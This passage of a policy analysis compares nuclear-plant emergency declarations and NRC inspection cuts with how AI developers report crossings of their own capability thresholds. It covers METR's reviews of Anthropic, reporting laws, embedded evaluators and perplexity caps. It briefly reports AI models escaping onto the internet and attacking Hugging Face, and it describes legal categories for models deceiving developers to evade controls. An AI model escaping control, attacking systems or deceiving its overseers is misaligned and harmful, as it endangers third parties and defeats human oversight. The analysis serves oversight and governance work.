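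If routine inspections found 38% fewer problems, the NRC would miss roughly one serious problem a year. These inspections, which exclude event follow-up and similar checks, presumably produced about 35% of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, or about three a year across the country. The number missed could be lower because the staff tried to cut the least productive inspections, or higher if plants become less careful when they expect fewer visits.

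For emergency preparedness, the case depends more on what inspectors and operators report. Every performance indicator that left the Green band in the ten years to 2024 involved a sudden disturbance at a plant, so no operator's drill and exercise score can have fallen below 90% in that time. Crews may really be that good, but operators score these drills themselves, and their high scores before 2010 coincided with failures in real events.

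The NRC could cut its own inspections of emergency preparedness with more confidence if operators found most of the problems. The staff's paper doesn't show how many problems operators found. It divides Green findings into those that inspectors identified and those that became apparent on their own, but it doesn't give this split for emergency preparedness. The closest figure is the staff's estimate that operators identified about 20% of White findings across all areas. This suggests that the NRC can't count on operators to find most serious weaknesses, but emergency preparedness may differ from the average.

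### Objections to the cuts, and the NRC's answer

The most detailed public objection from inside the agency came from a commissioner who voted for most of the plan. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) accepted the evidence of better performance but warned against judging inspections only by how serious their findings are. The warning was about engineering inspections, which check how close equipment is to failing. Most of their findings are minor because inspectors arrive before anything has failed. The same reasoning applies to a radiation monitor with a wrong alarm setting, which does no harm until there is an emergency to declare. Marzano still approved the cuts in emergency preparedness.

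Marzano opposed the plan to abolish the team inspection of how operators find and correct their own problems. Ten years of results strongly supported the staff's case. Inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the procedure that includes this inspection, but only 12 were White, and none of those came from the team inspection. Marzano replied that the team provides an overall view of an operator's system that inspectors don't get by examining problems one at a time, and warned that losing the team while also raising the threshold for findings could turn "a proactive process into a reactive one". The commissioners sided with Marzano and kept a reduced version of the inspection.

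Marzano also observed that the changes together mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies", which is the main reason the studies of self-reporting matter here. The Norwegian importers disclosed much less on their own than inspectors found, but unlike nuclear operators, they were new to enforcement. Marzano asked the staff to assess the effects of the changes by December 2028, and again a year later, when the first three-year cycle ends.

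The staff's formal dissent over the threshold for findings apparently came from the NRC's Region III office, which the paper's sign-off sheet lists as not concurring. The NRC did not publish the dissent, so outsiders can't judge its argument. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported in March that the proposals for the wider reorganisation included eliminating the office that coordinates nuclear security and emergency response.

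The objections from Congress concern the NRC's reasoning more than its figures. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency, wrote to its chairman on 18 September 2026. In the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, they didn't dispute that plants had improved. They gave the NRC 15 days to justify each change, hand over every formal staff dissent with management's response, and explain how it would notice unintended effects such as "reduced regulatory visibility" and what would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. The letter covers the whole reform programme, and many of the specific questions are about radiation limits, not inspections.

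When the NRC adopted the cuts in March, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the changes "right-size" oversight to match the industry's high level of safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The agency added that some areas took up many inspection hours but produced few findings or safety benefits, and that operators had strong emergency preparedness practices. This is a reasonable argument for moving inspectors to riskier work, but weaker evidence that the old inspections achieved little, because an inspection that keeps operators careful will also produce few findings.

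Murray and Kaptur also asked for baseline data against which to measure the effects of the reforms. The choice of data will matter because the number of findings will probably fall regardless of safety, given the shorter inspections and the higher threshold. Counts of trips, and of precursors that begin with an obvious event, would be better measures of whether plants have become less safe. But an operator's failure to declare an Unusual Event might not affect either count.

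## How AI developers report their own threshold crossings today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds for their own models. Like an EAL, a capability threshold links a condition to a response chosen beforehand. But a control-room crew can usually tell from an instrument whether an EAL has been met, while a developer has to infer what a model can do from tests, staff surveys and trends. No government approves the companies' thresholds in advance.

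All three developers set thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A model could cross one of these while working entirely inside the company, months before anyone outside can use it. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could quickly bring on every other danger in its framework.

### Three companies, three thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

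| Threshold | The developer has crossed it when | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report; delays only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI: High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
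| OpenAI: Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google: acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | Stronger security; a written safety case before release or risky internal use |
| Google: automation | Models can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | The same, with the strongest security level in the framework |

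Suppose AI made each company's models improve three times as fast as before. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold if the trend looked likely to speed up further. Google would presumably have crossed the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI would still be below the speed it counts as Critical, five times the 2024 pace. AI developers have no common guide like the one most nuclear plants' EALs are based on, so their decisions are harder to compare.

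Google's acceleration threshold requires that AI has already sped up progress, whereas many EALs are meant to trigger a declaration before any harm. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Google also has a separate "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. But Google may raise the alert threshold if it decides that a model that has reached it is still far from the critical level and poses acceptable risk.

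Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. In its example, more computing power and better methods together normally improve training ninefold in a year, so a doubling would mean a factor of 81. In July 2026 it clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would not have accelerated. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

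### Who decides, and who hears about it

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

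Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no limit on how long making it may take. At a nuclear plant, the 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency start when the evidence becomes available to staff.

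The rule on outside review has a similar weakness. Anthropic must have an outside organisation review a risk report if the public version leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the AI-research threshold. So the policy guarantees a review only after Anthropic has declared a crossing, not when it may have wrongly concluded that there was none. But the trust can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has allowed reviews that the policy didn't require. At least 200 employees also see the full report.

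OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. Management then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, but none tested it for self-improvement. The critique also says the framework doesn't define the safeguards that would allow work on a Critical model to continue.

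Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. The evidence can include Google's own record of how much AI is speeding up its research. The only set time for a full assessment is before a model's first release outside the company, though Google says it also assesses models at other stages. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share information with governments where that would help. A crossing that Google believes it has under control doesn't meet that condition. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

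### Crossings declared in doubt

Developers have several times acted as if a model had crossed a threshold without being sure that it had. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Anthropic could no longer rule out a crossing, so it had to use stronger safeguards.

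In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

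OpenAI made a more serious declaration on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but other work on the model continued. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

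Of these cases, this one is most like a nuclear declaration, because OpenAI acted within days, before release and while it was still unsure how capable the model was. But OpenAI announced it voluntarily, and only OpenAI knows when its staff first had reason to suspect that the model was that capable.

Two weeks earlier, critics had accused OpenAI of failing to declare a crossing. OpenAI models had broken out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, then its newest model, as High in cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

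The threshold's wording supports either side. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. One attack doesn't show that it can. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, which is closer to what happened. Another expert told Fortune that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Nobody outside OpenAI has the authority to settle the question, and the company later said only that Astra had played no part in the attack.

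### The dispute over Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Anthropic has said the most about the AI-research threshold, so its decisions are the easiest to follow. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

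In July, Anthropic reported in its system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. By August, Anthropic was less confident. According to Benzinga (2026), that month's risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The report also said that the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, still rated the risk as low.

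METR then examined the August report with access to a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

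On the same day, METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

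The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends partly on the period chosen for comparison. Suppose the company's index of capabilities used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19. The ratio is 1.9, just below the threshold. If the old rate was 9 points instead, the ratio is 2.1, and Anthropic has crossed it. Its policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping in 2025, including that year in the baseline makes the speed-up look too small, while leaving out an even faster stretch before then makes it look too large.

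*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The article also reports that Anthropic had just told investors, in the prospectus for its public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress would take a far larger increase in researchers' labour. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, and making it two to three times as fast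 takes about four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

These figures are rough, but they show why a staff survey is hard to use as a test. In the same model, employees who work three times as fast would improve methods only about 1.7 times as fast, and would speed up overall progress by even less. A company could report a large productivity gain and correctly say it had not crossed the threshold.

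Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's reports, and again decided that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to its conclusion on this threshold. More broadly, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what result would have changed its mind.

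Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what is public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. So the company may have made an honest judgement in a close case.

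A declaration by Anthropic would now change less than it once would have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that its model is safe. This gives Anthropic less reason to avoid declaring a crossing, but also makes a declaration less useful to everyone else.

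### What the law requires

A developer can report harm, such as an injury or a stolen model, or that a model has become capable of causing harm. Most of the deadlines in the three main laws are for reports of harm. Two of these laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover the most advanced models, and the third, the EU's AI Act, covers AI more generally. All three companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the EU law.

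| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
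| Information about capability | A report with each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A report with each new model | Notice within two weeks of meeting a computing threshold; a detailed report at release |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

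#### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of the four, this is the closest to a report of capability, because a developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. But the duty depends on what the model did, and a model can cross an AI-research threshold without deceiving anyone.

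The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A crossing could appear in one of these summaries, perhaps months later, but it might not. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass casualties from a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, and it doesn't list faster AI research among them.

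SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. This may not make Anthropic's 30-day promise a legal duty, because Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate framework for the new legal requirements. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable under this requirement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a company in a case as close as the one over Anthropic's threshold.

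New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but the act gives developers less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or have good reason to believe one has. Including "good reason to believe" makes it harder to gain time by putting off a conclusion, much like the NRC's "should have known" test. But the rule applies to incidents, not to capabilities.

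#### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU rule is the closest match to a nuclear declaration because it sets a short deadline for reporting that a model has crossed a preset threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model meets this condition once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer).

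Developers plan training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice before training starts. If a company decides on 1 March to train a model with five times the threshold amount, the notice is due by 15 March, even if the run begins in April. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can classify a model on its own initiative, including after a warning from a panel of scientists, so it does not rely entirely on developers to report.

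A count of operations is nearly as objective as a meter reading, and it would be hard for a company to get it wrong by honest mistake. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. Two models trained with equal computing can differ greatly in ability, and a developer can improve a model afterwards with better tools and further training. Every leading model is now far above 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not whether it has become dangerous in some new way.

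The code of practice calls for more information about what models can do. Developers who sign it define their own risk levels and send the AI Office a report on each model at release. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the things to consider, so they could have to update the report if a released model crosses a threshold for that ability. A model that a company uses only for its own research might not have a report to update.

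The code gives a developer two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

#### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has played down a crossing. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices that AI now does most of the research may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

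The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's labour law protects employees who report a danger to public safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These protections all depend on a breach or a danger. They might not cover an employee who believes that the company has crossed its own AI-research threshold but that the risk is still low, a situation METR thought plausible for Anthropic's July models. Anthropic's policy goes somewhat further. It promises to protect staff who report possible breaches of the policy itself, and to let them report to at least one person who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

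#### If a developer crossed the threshold tomorrow

None of the three laws requires prompt notice that a model has crossed an AI-research threshold. Suppose a company concluded that an unreleased model had doubled the speed of its research, and nothing had gone wrong. In California, the company might mention this in its next summary of risks from internal use. In New York, it would have nothing to report, even after that state's law takes effect in January. The European Commission should already know about the model if its training passed the computing threshold, but the company would not have to notify the Commission again about the faster research.

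## Whether the nuclear checks would work for AI developers

A new law could require AI developers to report promptly when a model crosses an AI-research threshold, and it could copy the nuclear arrangement to do so. The company would decide whether it had crossed the threshold and declare it, and a regulator would check. The argument for this rests on five premises, each describing something that is at least partly true of nuclear plants:

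- The company and the regulator agree on the thresholds beforehand.
- A named person has to decide by a deadline.
- Some of the evidence survives outside the company's control.
- A declaration is not an admission of fault and costs the company little.
- The company will have to deal with the same regulator for years.

If these conditions also held for AI developers, a company would have little room to redefine a threshold or to delay or hide a decision. They don't hold perfectly even for nuclear plants, and some fit AI developers much worse, though a law could make up part of the difference.

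### Agreeing on thresholds beforehand

Engineers know what tends to happen when a reactor loses cooling water, but nobody knows as much about what follows from a model's test score. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers partly because "the tests don't exist yet". Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, says that AI is hard to measure and that freezing a perfect set of rules won't work. Both sources are defending a bill, not discussing nuclear plants. But if they are right, AI thresholds modelled on EALs would look more precise than they were.

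Nuclear thresholds change too. NEI revised its guide in 2024, and each plant's list includes a threshold for "other conditions" that nobody foresaw. A regulator could also approve the method for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. For Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, the method would specify the index of capabilities, the baseline period and how to estimate AI's contribution. The company then couldn't switch to a more convenient baseline after seeing the result.

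This would still leave the measurement uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. A law could deal with this by requiring a declaration as soon as the developer can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's older policy did for other dangers. The top of METR's range is about 1.6 times its central estimate. If estimates stay that rough, a developer would have to declare once its central estimate reached about 1.27, well before most people would agree that progress had doubled. That would be acceptable if a declaration only brought in outside evaluators and tighter security, but much harder to defend if it stopped the company's work.

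### A deadline and a person to meet it

The nuclear rule counts its 15 minutes from when the evidence becomes available. That starting point is more useful to AI developers than the 15-minute limit, which would make no sense for a trend that takes months to appear. Anthropic's 30-day promise does not count from that point.

A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress has a similar weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who never completed the assessment would therefore not face this deadline.

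Suppose instead that a developer has 14 days to assess the evidence and one more to notify the regulator. If its progress index first shows a doubling on 1 March, the developer must decide by 15 March and notify the regulator by 16 March, even if nobody opens the report until the second week. Within days of running the tests, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so two weeks seems feasible for a company with its tests ready. A developer could still delay the start of the 14 days by not running a test, so the law would also need to set how often developers run them.

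Anthropic already names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer as the people who decide. The chief executive has far more at stake than a Shift Manager, including the company's products, its share price and its position against competitors. A Shift Manager can declare an emergency without anyone's permission. A law could give the Responsible Scaling Officer the same freedom by letting either person declare a crossing alone and requiring both to sign a decision not to declare one. The officer would still be an employee, and a chief executive who wanted fewer declarations could appoint someone reluctant to make them.

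### Evidence that survives outside the company

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

Nuclear operators hold most of the evidence about their own emergencies too. Some AI evidence lasts longer, though. A high radiation reading may be gone in an hour, but a developer can store a copy of a model, and an outsider can test it a year later for skill at hacking or biology. Research speed can't be measured again later, because it depends on the company's staff, computers and methods at the time, as well as on its models. To check the AI-research threshold, an outsider has to be watching at the time or rely on records that the company couldn't rewrite.

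### Evaluators inside the company

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December and have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
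| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who is behind it | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

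The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to creating an equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. "No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Nuclear operators do make the first judgement about their own emergencies, but an inspector works at the plant. Under the draft, evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. The test before internal use is essential for catching a company whose unreleased model crosses the AI-research threshold.

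Evaluators could be present when problems begin more easily than nuclear inspectors can. A resident inspector is on site at the start of only about one emergency in four. AI research speeds up over weeks or months, so an evaluator who worked ordinary office hours would miss little. Evaluators would also have few companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so even ten evaluators at each would total about 50 people. At that scale, the institute argues, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to assess every model before release is only as strong as the agency behind it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

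Evidence would be harder to interpret at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. A resident inspector can compare a meter reading with an approved list, but an AI evaluator would often have to interpret data that the company's own researchers disagree about. Even with confidential information from Anthropic, METR couldn't determine how much progress had sped up. Embedded evaluators would therefore be better at stopping a company from ignoring or hiding evidence than at deciding close cases.

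Keeping AI evaluators from becoming too friendly with the company they evaluate would require rules like the NRC's for resident inspectors, and probably a ban on owning its shares or negotiating a job there.

#### Private evaluators

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private organisations instead. According to the Washington Examiner article, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have these organisations monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Reporting every six months is far too slow to catch a missed crossing, unless the organisations must also report any they find immediately.

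It also matters who pays the verifier. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants next year's contract, much as the private auditors in Gujarat did. Private AI verifiers would have about five developers as customers, so they would depend heavily on each one. Assigning verifiers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did, would therefore be more valuable than in a large market, but there would also be fewer verifiers to choose from. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic later agreed to revise part of the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

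Government evaluators may not be independent either. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, are subject to industry influence. It also points out that METR, though a non-profit, gets early access to models and some free computing from the companies it evaluates.

#### Voluntary access and the wait for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law requires it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access" and wants Congress to require them, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed at which AI improves AI. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* had called in September for independent monitors at every company. A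 developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably send them home for asking awkward questions, which a nuclear plant operator can't do to a resident inspector.

A law could take effect too late for the first time a developer crosses its threshold. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main measures would start in July 2028. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but until the evaluators started work, the Secretary would depend on the company or a whistleblower to learn of an emergency.

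### A live feed from the developer

A data link like ERDS could show a regulator how much computing a developer uses, how its models score on tests and what share of its research AI does.

Computing use is the easiest measure to verify, because a cloud provider or data centre owner may have its own records. But it doesn't show how efficiently the developer uses its computers, and better methods are a large part of what AI contributes to research. Test scores come closer to measuring ability, but the best models already get top scores on many tests, and the developer decides how much effort to put into getting a good score.

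Small errors in measuring the share of research done by AI matter a great deal, though it sounds like the most direct measure. Suppose AI does 80% of researchers' work without supervision, and the rest takes as long as before. Each researcher then gets five times as much done. At 90%, each gets ten times as much done, which is about the increase in labour that Cotra thinks it would take to double overall progress. The regulator would therefore have to tell 80% from 90%. Counting the code that AI writes wouldn't be enough, because researchers also choose experiments and interpret the results, and those may be the slow parts.

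#### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as another measure that developers could share. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8.

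Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability. This resembles a series of EALs, except that the developer would have to act before reaching the next one.

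Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, for example for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Perplexity doesn't measure that stage, so a company close to a limit could stop pretraining early and make up the difference there.

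Ivanov's study of models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives some evidence of how much a developer could gain this way. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore slow progress by half at most. Ivanov isn't sure the finding holds for the leading companies' private models, and companies under a cap would have more reason than before to improve models in other ways.

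Perplexity may still be more informative than computing use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who prefers it because it reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz supports it as one measure among several, and nuclear specialists also rely on more than one gauge. But a low perplexity doesn't show that AI has sped up research, so perplexity couldn't replace the other figures in the feed.

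#### Who should control the switch

An operator turns on ERDS after declaring an Alert, so the link doesn't help the NRC catch an Alert that the operator failed to declare. A feed that an AI developer switched on after declaring a threshold crossing would have the same defect, so the feed should run all the time.

This would be less burdensome than at a nuclear plant, because a weekly report would be enough. Five developers would send 260 reports a year, which a small team could read. But two of the objections to continuous nuclear monitoring still apply. A company that failed to notice it had crossed a threshold could complain that the regulator had the same data and said nothing. A government database of every developer's perplexity figures would also be an attractive target for spies. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI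 stands.

Developers could instead deposit encrypted data with a third party. The regulator would open a random sample, and the full record if it suspected the company had missed a threshold crossing. This wouldn't give the regulator an early warning, but it would stop a company from changing its figures later. The figures would still come from the company's own systems, so somebody would have to check them at the source. If the developer didn't own the data centre, the owner's computing records could serve as one such check.

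### Auditing the decision afterwards

The main arrangement for later review is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are choosing auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

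An audit of internal controls can also fail to check whether the developer's decision was right. It might confirm only that the right people met, read the right documents and signed a decision that no threshold had been crossed. NRC inspectors, by contrast, check whether the plant's decision was right.

To do the same, an auditor of an AI developer would need records that the company might not otherwise keep:

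- every version of the threshold and of the method for measuring it, with dates;
- all test results, including runs that the company discarded and its reasons for discarding them;
- stored copies of the models, including those it never released;
- weekly figures for computing use, research progress and the work that AI did;
- the written decision, with any dissent.

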